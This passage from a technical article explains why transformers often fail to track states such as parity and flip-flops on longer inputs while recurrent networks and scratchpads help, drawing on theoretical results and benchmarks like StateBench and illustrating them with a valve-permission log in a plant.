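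Layer normalization, a standard component, can restore the network's confidence by rescaling each vector to a standard size, which magnifies tiny differences. With it, Chiang and Cholak could make the loss as small as they liked at any length, but only if the rescaling formula left out a small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, the loss on long strings again approached that of a coin flip.

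*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that two layers are the minimum for a transformer to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two sums, and every bit contributes separately to each sum. The answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of simple polynomials, and a known theorem limits how sensitive those signs can be. As a result, the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, while parity has an average sensitivity of $n$.

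The same work removes some unrealistic features of earlier constructions, such as position encodings that depend on the total length. Its four-layer transformer uses ordinary softmax attention, needs no layer normalization, and also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Like the two-layer version, it finds the position whose number equals the count. That position's score exceeds all others by a margin that grows at least as fast as $n^6$, so adding more events never dilutes the attention on it. But the position encoding includes the tenth power of the position, which is already $10^{20}$ at position 100, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything like this.

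### Why training rarely finds them

Chiang and Cholak trained a transformer with the same shape and position encodings as their two-layer solution, but it did not learn parity. Training also failed with the many other settings they tried.

In the exact solution, the weight that computes $k/n$ is 1. Varying it in either direction makes the loss swing rapidly up and down. If the weight is 1.02, a log with 50 presses looks like one with 51, so the answer is wrong. At 1.04 it looks like one with 52, and the answer is right again. With 5,000 presses, a weight of 1.0002 is enough to cause an error. Training adjusts each weight by following the slope of the loss, and here the slope often points away from the solution.

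The problem is not peculiar to that construction. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must be fragile in this way. They measure fragility by "sharpness", the average squared change in the output when every weight except the position encodings moves slightly in a random direction:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

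Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the output for string $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta$ is a random change of size $\rho$. If the outputs are −1 and +1, then on long enough strings the sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, however small $\rho$ is. The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For majority, this bound falls toward 0 as strings get longer, so the theorem does not rule out low sharpness. For parity it is 1, the same squared change that would result if the altered network output 0 on every string, so a tiny change in the weights can erase the answer.

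The proof relies on layer normalization, which has to divide by a very small number to turn a difference of order $1/n$ into a clear answer. A random change in the weights usually makes that number larger, which sharply reduces the magnification.

This explains the failure on longer strings as well as the difficulty of training. A trained network never has exactly the ideal weights. Even if the ideal weights would work at every length, an error in the weights may be harmless at 20 events but make the answer wrong at some greater length.

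Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on transformers trained at single lengths from 4 to 30 bits, with ten starting points for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the value of the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero, as one would expect if training had just reached a narrow minimum.

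Training also seems to start far from such holes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports that randomly initialized transformers have sensitivities heavily skewed toward zero under four common ways of choosing initial weights. In its experiments, transformers trained on parity did not reach the sensitivity the task requires.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long strings, so it does not predict the length at which a given network will fail. It covers transformers in which every position sees the whole string, whereas in most language models each position sees only what came before it. It describes the loss around a solution but not the path that training takes. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that the theory applies only to yes-or-no functions of bits, with every string equally likely. The theory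 does extend beyond parity, since *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies the same growth in sensitivity for multiplication and for finding a median.

A scratchpad removes the obstacle by keeping the sensitivity of each step constant. The network writes down the state after every event, so each new state depends only on the previous one and one new event. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with a scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. The plant's engineers could get a similar benefit by having each press add an entry such as "now unlocked" to the log. The agent would then need only the latest of these entries, so the task would change from parity to a flip-flop.

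### Counting presses instead of tracking the state

Some transformers do learn parity at a given length without a scratchpad. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), by the team that later built the flip-flop language, studies how this is possible. It defines a shortcut as a solution that needs far fewer layers than there are events. A recurrent network processes 100 events in 100 steps, but a transformer might have only six layers.

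One kind of shortcut combines updates before applying them. In the toggle log, every event means either "flip" or "keep", and two flips in a row are equivalent to one "keep". A network can combine neighboring events in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one update remains, which takes seven rounds for 128 events. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind, because any two consecutive updates are equivalent to a single update.

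Parity has a shorter solution, in which a single attention layer counts the presses and a feedforward network converts the count into "odd" or "even". This is consistent with the proof that one layer is too few, because that proof is about a single network that has to work at every length. Here, the feedforward network needs more units whenever the maximum length increases, because it effectively stores a table of which counts are odd.

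Such a table can be correct for every count it contains but give no rule for the next one. It also has the zigzag shape that makes parity hard to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links this shape to the difficulty, arguing that a more strongly curved function in the feedforward network should produce a more sharply curved loss.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new strings. The networks can't have done this by memorizing strings, since they saw at most a million of the $2^{100}$ possible ones for parity. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued.

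The team then varied how often 1s appeared in the test strings. Accuracy fell as this frequency moved away from the training value of one half. When they sorted the strings by their number of 1s, the errors occurred at counts that were rare in training. This is good evidence that the networks use the counting shortcut, although the team did not fully work out what the networks compute.

The table can be sparse at high counts. About one in 3.5 million random 100-bit strings has 75 or more 1s, so a training set of a million strings probably contains none with that many. If an operator pressed the toggle 80 times in a log of 100 events, the agent would have to look up a count it had never seen, and an error there would be a lapse. More than 99.9% of random 200-event logs have over 75 presses, so at that length the failure becomes general.

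In the experiments, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as soon as strings exceeded the training length, while an LSTM's stayed perfect. One possible reason was that the transformers had not been trained on position numbers above 100. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training to include larger ones improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. Removing position encodings had a similar effect. A transformer's accuracy did stay perfect when it wrote out the states one at a time and its attention favored recent symbols. It had learned to update the state step by step, as a recurrent network does, and so lost the speed of the shortcut.

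### How much data parity takes

If transformers fail mainly on inputs missing from training, one remedy would be to train on every length the agent will meet. Ebrahimi and colleagues used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how much data this takes. In their main task, the network reads a list of numbers from 0 to $m-1$ and must give their sum modulo $m$, which is the remainder after dividing by $m$. With $m = 2$ this is parity, and a larger $m$ means an automaton with more states.

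They compared three forms of supervision. For the input 2 1 0 3 4 and modulus 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0:

| Supervision | What the network has to output |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0, after the last number |
| Scratchpad | 2 3 3 1 0, one after another, once it has read the whole input |
| Aligned labels | 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, each at the moment it reads the matching number |

For each combination of task and network, a search looked for the smallest training set that was sufficient. A size counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 configurations (three learning rates and five random seeds) reached a very low loss on new strings from the same distribution. The transformer had six layers and each recurrent network had one. These are the results for parity on strings of 2 to 20 bits:

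| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Linear recurrent network with a full update matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Scratchpad | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Aligned labels | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

"Not learned" means that even the largest available training set, of up to 16 million strings, was not enough. The entries of 2 are less surprising than they look, because two strings can contain up to 40 labels and only the best configuration had to succeed. The tests used at most 2,000 strings, so a model that failed on one string in 5,000 would often have passed.

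A scratchpad helps a transformer, while aligned labels help a recurrent network. With aligned labels, a transformer still has to compute the twentieth sum from all twenty numbers in a single pass, so the labels do not lower the sensitivity. With a scratchpad, it can look up the sum it has just written and add one number. A recurrent network benefits from receiving each label at the step when its hidden state should match that label. With a scratchpad, it has to reproduce all the running sums after reading the whole input, so it must remember the input as well as the state.

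The gap widens quickly with the number of states. The table gives the smallest sufficient training set when the longest string has 5 numbers and when it has 20:

| Modulus | Transformer, scratchpad | Transformer, aligned labels | LSTM, aligned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 → 744 | 27 → 2,000 | 4 → 2 |
| 3 | 78 → 1,200 | 180 → 66,800 | 18 → 6 |
| 5 | 148 → 1,700 | 671 → 2 million | 153 → 80 |

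At modulus 5 and length 20, the transformer needed more than a thousand times as many strings with aligned labels as with a scratchpad. The LSTM needed fewer strings when they were longer, since each string contains more examples of the same update. In both columns, the transformer needed more strings as length increased, even though longer strings gave it more labels too.

### A separate solution for each length

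The transformer needs extra training strings largely because it has to handle several lengths at once. At modulus 5 with a scratchpad, 30 training strings were enough when every string had exactly 10 numbers, but the transformer needed 1,100 when the lengths ranged from 2 to 10.

Ebrahimi and colleagues turn this comparison into a "sharing factor":

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{strings needed by separate models, one per length, added together}}{\text{strings needed by one model for all lengths}}$$

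$\kappa$ is well above 1 if a network applies the same update at every length, because what it learns from one length helps with the others, and about 1 if it learns each length in isolation. The transformer's $\kappa$ was about 1 or lower with every form of supervision. With a scratchpad it was only 0.28, meaning that one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as the separate models combined, so the lengths were interfering with one another. Both recurrent networks had a $\kappa$ far above 1 with aligned labels or final answers alone, but about 1 with a scratchpad. Mamba's $\kappa$ was only slightly higher than the transformer's with aligned labels and final answers. The same pattern appeared when the task was to track permutations of five objects.

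The layout of the scratchpad may account for part of the interference. The network writes its sums after the whole input, so in a string of $n$ numbers, the next number to add is always about $n$ symbols back. The network can learn this distance from a few strings of the same length, but the distance changes with each new length. That would also explain why Liu and colleagues' scratchpad carried over to longer strings while this one did not.

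On strings twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored within a few hundredths of chance under all three forms of supervision, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With aligned labels, both recurrent networks scored 1.00 on parity in every setting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which follows the design of the language model GPT-2 and learns a separate vector for each position. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training string, so the transformer would probably do badly on longer inputs for many tasks. But the untrained vectors can't explain the low sharing factors, which Ebrahimi and colleagues measured entirely within the training lengths.

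Adding longer training strings may not be a practical solution either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalizing transformers in the general case, and that even for one restricted class, any algorithm has to train on exponentially long strings. These results concern a guarantee of perfect generalization, so they don't rule out a network that works well enough at the lengths that occur in a plant. Ebrahimi and colleagues' figures suggest that such a network will need far more training data with each increase in length or in the number of states, unless it writes down the state as it goes or updates it recurrently.

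## Which automata do trained networks carry over to longer inputs?

Standard transformers fail to generalize either parity or the flip-flop to much longer inputs, while an LSTM generalizes both. Engineers can't predict from these two automata how a network will handle others, so researchers have trained networks on large collections of tasks and looked for a property that predicts which tasks the networks can still perform on longer inputs.

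### Fifteen tasks and four kinds of memory

An early candidate was the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. It sorts languages, meaning sets of strings, by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton. Context-free languages also need a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols where the machine can reach only the top one. Context-sensitive languages need a tape of limited length where the machine can reach every cell, and the highest level needs an unlimited tape. Each level includes the ones below it. Parity is regular, while reversing a string takes a stack, because the last symbol in has to be the first out, and writing a string out twice takes a tape.

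In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) sorted 15 tasks into these levels: four regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. They trained 20,910 networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network's score was the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test strings. For each architecture, they took the best score across ten random seeds and several training settings, and counted a task as solved if that score reached 90%.

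The architectures were a simple recurrent network, the same network with a stack or a tape attached, an LSTM, and a transformer with five alternative ways of encoding position. The table gives the scores on eight of the tasks:

| Level | Task | Guessing | Simple recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Parity | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
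| Regular | Position after moves around a circle of five places | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61.9% |
| Regular | Are the first and last symbols equal? | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Context-free | Reverse a string | 50% | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Context-sensitive | Write a string twice | 50% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 57.6% | 52.8% |
| Context-sensitive | Add two binary numbers | 50% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 100% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
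| Context-sensitive | Multiply two binary numbers | 50% | 50.0% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Context-sensitive | Sort symbols of five kinds | 20% | 27.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 99.3% | 91.9% |

Of the 15 tasks, the simple recurrent network solved 4, the version with a stack 7, the version with a tape 11, the LSTM 5 and the transformer 2. The hierarchy predicts the recurrent networks' results well. The simple network solved exactly the regular tasks, and each richer memory added tasks from the next level up. Delétang and colleagues also examined the simple network's hidden states after it had learned parity and found four clusters, one for each combination of the current parity and the latest symbol. Parity needs only two states, but the four clusters still recognizably form a finite automaton.

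The transformer doesn't fit the hierarchy, since it failed on parity at the bottom level but passed on sorting two levels up. Sorting five kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind. On the circle task, the transformer had also learned to count the moves of each type, but attention gave it their relative frequencies instead of their counts. As the strings grew, the values for different answers moved closer together until the network could no longer tell them apart. The same $1/n$ problem makes parity hard. The results suggest that a useful classification for transformers should start from counting rather than from stacks and tapes.

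### What a 90% pass mark hides

A parity string has a single answer, so a network that scores 90% may be wrong on one string in ten. The score is also averaged over lengths, so a network that was perfect up to length 408 and guessed on longer strings would score 90% on parity and count as having solved it. A score of 100.0%, rounded to one decimal place, still allows one error in 2,000 reads, five times the error rate of the 99.99% reader from the earlier examples. Delétang and colleagues observed that accuracy fell slightly with length on some solved tasks, which they attributed to small numerical errors that accumulate with each update of the state.

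Scoring an architecture by its best seed hides another kind of failure. Averaged over seeds, the transformer scored 67.7% on comparing the first and last symbols and 35.7% on sorting, so by that measure it solved none of the tasks. The simple recurrent network averaged 95.5% on parity, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. Nine perfect runs and one at 55% would produce those figures. The best seed is a fair measure of whether an architecture can learn a task, which was the benchmark's purpose, but an engineer who trains only one network for a valve may not get the best seed.

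Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, measured how much difference a small margin for error makes. One of their languages consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After the first b, the remaining b's and the end marker are completely predictable. They trained networks on as few as 100 strings and tested them on the next strings in order of length. A score of 10 means that a network learned from 100 strings and passed on the next 10,000, and a score of 1 means that it learned from 1,000 and passed on the next 1,000.

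To pass the lenient version, a network had to get 99.5% of the predictable symbols right. A network that always predicts another b would pass without having learned the language. It misses the end of every string, but the 10,000 test strings ran from 21 to 10,020 b's and contained about 50 million predictable symbols, so its 10,000 errors leave it at 99.98%.

| Network | Score, 99.5% required | Score, 100% required |
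|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | below 1 |
| LSTM with a stack | 10 | below 1 |
| Recurrent network with a more flexible memory | 10 | 1 |
| Recurrent network trained for shortest description | 10 | 10 |

Across six languages and these four networks, 12 of the 24 combinations scored at least 1 with the margin and only 4 did without it. Training for the network in the bottom row instead minimized the total number of bits needed to write down the network and the data given the network. An evolutionary search, not gradient descent, found a solution with a single hidden unit, and it was still perfect at 35,000 b's, when Lan and colleagues stopped the test. But the method failed on strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, even with the margin. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the search not finding the best network.

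All six languages need more memory than a finite automaton has, but the same scoring problem arises with finite automata. If an engineer scores the valve agent on predicting every entry in its log, and one entry in a thousand depends on the permission bit, the agent can get all of those entries wrong and still score 99.9%.

### A language for counting

C-RASP is a small programming language that captures the kind of counting transformers do well. At each position in a string, a program can check which symbol is there, count how many positions so far met some condition, compare sums of such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Programs in the version discussed here have no access to position numbers.

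Suppose that every worker who enters the area behind the valve hangs a padlock on it and removes the padlock on leaving, and that the valve has room for two. The agent may open the valve only when no padlock is left. This is the same problem as matching brackets nested at most two deep, which *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* uses as its worked example. In words, the program is:

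1. `on` = number of "padlock on" events so far
2. `off` = number of "padlock off" events so far
3. `legal` = `on − off` is between 0 and 2
4. `clean` = the number of positions so far where `legal` was false is 0
5. `free` = `clean` is true and `on` equals `off`

On a short log it runs like this:

| Event | on | on | reading | off | off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `on` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
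| `off` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `on − off` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `free` | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The program is correct for logs of any length. Line 4 works like a violation state, because a count of past illegal positions can never return to zero.

An earlier proof showed that transformers can generalize in length on any task C-RASP can express, and in experiments they usually failed to do so on other tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (August 2026) gives the first procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can track any given finite automaton. The procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of states and symbols.

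### Why the flip-flop and parity fall outside

The procedure looks for counters that stay bounded. It gives each event $\sigma$ a weight $E(\sigma)$ and each state $q$ a value $V(q)$, and requires that whenever $\sigma$ moves the machine from $q_1$ to $q_2$,

$$V(q_2) = V(q_1) + E(\sigma)$$

If the equations have a solution that gives two states different values, a program can tell those states apart by adding up the weights of the events so far. The equations only have to hold within each group of states that can all reach one another, since a program can use counting to check whether a one-way move has happened.

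Counters that violate the equation do not help. For each such counter, some loop of events returns the machine to the same state but leaves the counter higher or lower. If the loop repeats often enough, the counter passes every threshold written into the program. From then on, each comparison has the same result regardless of the current state.

| Machine | What the equations require | Values of the states |
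|---|---|---|
| Padlocks | "on" and "off" cancel, for example +1 and −1 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Lock and unlock buttons (flip-flop) | A second "unlock" changes nothing, so its weight is 0, and likewise for "lock" | equal |
| Toggle button (parity) | Two presses lead back to the same state, so twice the weight is 0 | equal |

The flip-flop logs "unlock, unlock, lock" and "unlock, lock, unlock" contain the same events in the same numbers, but the valve ends up locked after the first and unlocked after the second.

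This suggests redesigning the log so that the plant records "lock" and "unlock" only when the permission actually changes. The two events must then alternate, so the number of unlocks minus the number of locks is always 0 or 1. C-RASP can track this difference, and the strictly alternating language is among those the procedure accepts. However, one missing entry makes the count wrong for the rest of the log.

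Temperature readings also matter here because they remove a shortcut. If the log contained only locks and unlocks, a transformer could determine the state from the latest entry. Adding readings leaves the underlying automaton unchanged, since they don't affect the state, but the latest entry may no longer be a lock or unlock. The characterization deliberately treats both versions as the same task, on the grounds that state tracking should work despite irrelevant inputs.

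Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes showed in 1965 that every finite automaton can be built from flip-flops and simple groups (machines, such as parity, whose events are all reversible). C-RASP can express none of these parts. The automata it can express are exactly those that can be built from bracket counters of limited depth, like the padlock counter, by feeding the output of one into the next.

### Two languages that look alike

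Some of the procedure's results are far from obvious. For example, C-RASP can track the automaton for $(ab+bbaa)^*$ but not the one for $(ab+aabb)^*$. The first expression describes all strings made of the blocks $ab$ and $bbaa$ in any order, and the second describes all strings made of $ab$ and $aabb$.

In both cases $a$ and $b$ have to cancel, so give them the weights +1 and −1. The running totals within each block are:

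| Block | Running total |
|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1, 0 |
| $bbaa$ | −1, −2, −1, 0 |
| $aabb$ | 1, 2, 1, 0 |

In $(ab+bbaa)^*$, a total of −1 is ambiguous because it occurs both after $b$ and after $bba$. A second counter resolves this if it goes up by one when the total reaches −2 and down by one when an $a$ brings the total back to 0. This counter is 0 after $b$ and 1 after $bba$. It never drifts, because the block $ab$ brings the total back to 0 with a $b$, which doesn't change the counter.

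In $(ab+aabb)^*$ the ambiguous total is 1, which occurs after $a$ and after $aab$. Another $a$ may follow $a$ but not $aab$. A second counter can't distinguish the two places, because a $b$ leads from either one back to the start, so any counter that doesn't drift must have the same value in both. In the padlock version, workers enter alone or in pairs, and once one of a pair has left, nobody may enter until the other has left too. When there is one padlock on the valve, C-RASP can't determine whether a second is allowed.

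Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols behaved as C-RASP predicts on strings of up to 150, and earlier theories did not explain the difference between languages. Shortening a block can also change whether C-RASP can track a language. For $(ab+bba)^*$, one $b$ must cancel an $a$ in the block $ab$, but two must do so in $bba$. The weights of $a$ and $b$ must therefore both be 0, so C-RASP can't track the language.

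### How well the prediction held up

The main test covered 125 regular languages, some from earlier studies and the rest randomly generated. For each language, small GPT-2-style transformers without position encodings trained on strings of at most 50 symbols, then predicted the state after every symbol on strings of up to 500. The experimenters put a separator after each symbol and had the models predict the state there, to stop them from guessing it from the latest symbol.

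Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed just beyond them on the others. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern. It also held on a second set of 50 languages with deeper nesting, where the training strings had up to 200 symbols.

These results are stronger evidence about the failures than about the successes. For each language, the experimenters considered the configurations with perfect accuracy at the training lengths and picked the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, and the headline results show the best of the five. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a failure. A success shows only that some carefully chosen transformer can handle the language, and "near perfect" accuracy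 on 1,000 strings per range of lengths doesn't rule out occasional errors. The averages over the five runs separated the languages in the same way, so the successes are unlikely to be flukes either.

The characterization also applies only to transformers without position encodings, but most language models use such encodings. Position encodings enlarge the set of tasks, and no comparable decision procedure exists yet for transformers that use them.

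### StateBench's four levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from 2026, builds directly on Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. It sorts automata into four levels according to the parts they require, and its benchmark, StateBench, expresses each level as a kind of variable assignment:

| Level | Code | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4`, which nothing can change later | An alarm that stays on once it has gone off |
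| Aperiodic | `var x = 4`, which a later line can overwrite | Lock and unlock buttons |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | A toggle button |
| General finite | `x = y`, including swaps | Five valves whose permissions operators swap in pairs |

An r-trivial machine cannot return to a state it has left. The aperiodic level adds flip-flops, the soluble level adds counting in a cycle, and the general level adds reversible machines in which the order of events matters. C-RASP covers every r-trivial machine and part of the aperiodic level, including the padlock counter but not the flip-flop.

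To compare levels fairly, StateBench derives all four versions of a problem from one source. Suppose `x` starts at 7, `y` is 3, and values run from 0 to 99. A general finite problem might contain the line `x = y`. The soluble version replaces it with `x = x + 96`, which gives 3 after wrapping around at 100. The aperiodic version has `x = 3`, and the r-trivial version repeats the starting value, `x = 7`. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments are the same in all four versions.

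The levels differ in sensitivity, the share of steps at which altering a variable's value would affect the final result. The median is 8% for r-trivial or aperiodic problems and about 75% for soluble and general finite problems. Ordinary Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark fell into two groups, one with very high sensitivity and one with very low, so the harder levels have counterparts in practical code.

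The experiments used models with 275 million parameters, trained from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on problems with up to 64,000. The models included transformers and two forms of Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. In the standard form, the eigenvalues (the factors by which an update scales the stored content) can't be negative, while the extended form also allows negative ones.

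| Level | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet, standard | Gated DeltaNet, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | decline beyond the training lengths | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 |
| Aperiodic | decline beyond the training lengths | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 |
| Soluble | decline beyond the training lengths | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 |
| General finite | not fully learned even at the training lengths | declines right after 256 | holds to about 2,560, then declines |

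Models that mixed attention with Gated DeltaNet layers did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone. Within the general finite level, problems with higher sensitivity were harder even for models that had learned the task. Ordering the training problems by sensitivity made almost no difference.

### Where theory and results disagree

The transformers' decline on r-trivial problems is the result that fits the theory least well. C-RASP can express every r-trivial task, and the small transformers in the 125-language experiments generalized from 50 symbols to 500 on r-trivial languages. But StateBench's transformers without position encodings, the kind that the characterization covers, lost accuracy as soon as problems had more than 256 assignments. Only those with rotary encoding stayed accurate on longer problems, up to roughly ten times the training length.

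In StateBench's r-trivial problems, every assignment to a variable repeats the same value, so a longer problem generally contains more copies of the right answer and none that conflict with it. Attention dilution therefore isn't an obvious explanation for the gap. Selection may account for part of it, since StateBench reports no search comparable to the one over up to 1,000 starting points. The tasks also differ in size, and StateBench's involve following up to 16 variables at once. A proof that transformers can generalize on a task doesn't establish how much training this takes or how likely a given run is to succeed.

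Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell drew the line elsewhere, concluding in 2025 that transformers consistently fail on anything beyond r-trivial languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* replies that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages in the disputed region between r-trivial and the limit of C-RASP, and that their networks had to classify whole strings instead of predicting what comes next. Its newer experiments make the stronger case because they cover many more languages from that region. They still leave open whether transformers do worse on such languages when the training signal is a single yes or no per string.

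Grazzi and colleagues had proved that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues can't compute parity, yet the standard Gated DeltaNet, which is such a network, was perfect on soluble problems. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that rounding can make up for the missing negative eigenvalues. Whether the trained models rely on rounding is unknown.

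The extended Gated DeltaNet, by contrast, can track any finite automaton at any length if it has the right weights. The weights it learned in training solved general finite problems perfectly at the training lengths but stopped working at about ten times those lengths.

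## Are recurrent networks free of these errors?

A recurrent network carries its state forward and applies the same update at every event, as a finite automaton does. This similarity helps explain why a small LSTM made no errors on the flip-flop strings that caused errors in transformers. But some recurrent networks cannot represent certain automata. Those that can may still fail to learn them, or may learn a slightly inaccurate update that leads to errors after enough repetitions.

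Even classical recurrent networks have weak spots. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained small networks on 21 regular languages with strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500. The table shows four of the tasks, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 53.4% |
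| Position after moves around a circle of five places | 100% | 60.3 ± 2.4% | 25.8 ± 3.8% |
| What was the first symbol? | 82.2 ± 3.3% | 100% | 52.4 ± 1.7% |
| What were the first two symbols? | 65.4 ± 24.0% | 100% | 22.0 ± 11.9% |

In the last two tasks, the network has to hold an early fact through hundreds of irrelevant events. Tracking a violation state requires the same thing, because the network must remember one forbidden action for the rest of the log. The LSTM's gates do this well, while the simple network, which has no gates, is unreliable. On the circle task, the simple network does better than the LSTM, although the best LSTM of Delétang and colleagues scored 100%. Training settings and seeds can apparently matter as much as the architecture.

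Pert and colleagues got their best results from a network that reuses a learned operation in a different way. It combines events pairwise, like the shortcut that works for every finite automaton, but applies the same operation in every round. It scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks.

### Automata that S4 and Mamba cannot express

S4, an early linear recurrent network, multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so it scales each number in the hidden state separately. Merrill and colleagues proved that either restriction limits which automata the network can track.

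Their proof starts by writing the hidden state as a sum over all earlier inputs:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

The product in brackets is a power of one matrix in S4, and a separate product of ordinary numbers for each entry in Mamba. Circuits of constant depth can compute both kinds of product, and the sum, however long the input is. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute only what is in TC⁰, the complexity class of such circuits, which also contains what transformers can compute.

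Following five objects through arbitrary reorderings is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that S4 and Mamba cannot track five objects depends on this conjecture.

Reorderings are hard to track because the result depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose valves 1 and 2 swap permissions, and then valves 2 and 3 do. The permission that began at valve 1 ends up at valve 3. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up at valve 2. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so sensitivity to order must come from what the network adds at each step or from later layers. Those two sources are enough for the flip-flop, where each write erases the old bit. With complex factors, extra layers can also handle reorderings of three or four objects,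 but not of five if the conjecture holds.

In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to compose reorderings of five objects. A simple recurrent network learned to do this with one layer, as did a version of S4 with a full matrix that depended on the input.

### A factor of −1

Parity is a far simpler problem, and a linear recurrent network can track it with the sign of its hidden state. Suppose the state is +1 when the valve is locked and −1 when it is unlocked. Each press of the toggle button multiplies the state by −1, and any other event multiplies it by 1. The sign then shows whether the valve is locked after any number of events.

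Now suppose the factor for a press lies between 0 and 1. During a long run of presses, the state approaches a limit. Once the remaining distance is smaller than the network's precision, the output stops changing, even though the parity still flips at every press. Grazzi and colleagues use such a run to prove that parity needs a negative factor, or eigenvalue.

A negative factor is not enough if it applies to every event. S4D, a diagonal version of S4, can have one, but then it flips on temperature readings as well as presses. Standard Mamba can use different factors for the two, but none are negative. In *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) asked whether stacking the two kinds of layer would help. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because an S4D layer is right on a run of nothing but presses.

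Their new proof uses alternating logs, such as reading, press, reading, press. Over each pair of events, Mamba's combined factor is a product of two non-negative numbers, so the state settles as before. An S4D layer could flip in step with presses at one spacing, but a log can have any spacing. They proved that no stack of Mamba and S4D layers can track parity at every length in finite precision. With diagonal matrices, a single layer therefore has to combine both properties.

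They also trained two-layer networks on strings of length 8 and tested them on lengths up to 10,000. S4D, Mamba and the mixture all scored at least 99.7% in training but 50% on the longer strings. Only 256 strings of length 8 exist, so a network could have memorized them. But a simple recurrent network trained on strings of the same length scored 100% both in training and on the longer strings.

Allowing negative eigenvalues makes a large difference in practice. DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, multiplies its state by $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a unit vector. This scales the state's component along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the standard version $\beta$ is at most 1, so this factor is never negative. Raising the limit to 2 allows a factor of −1, which exactly flips the sign of that component.

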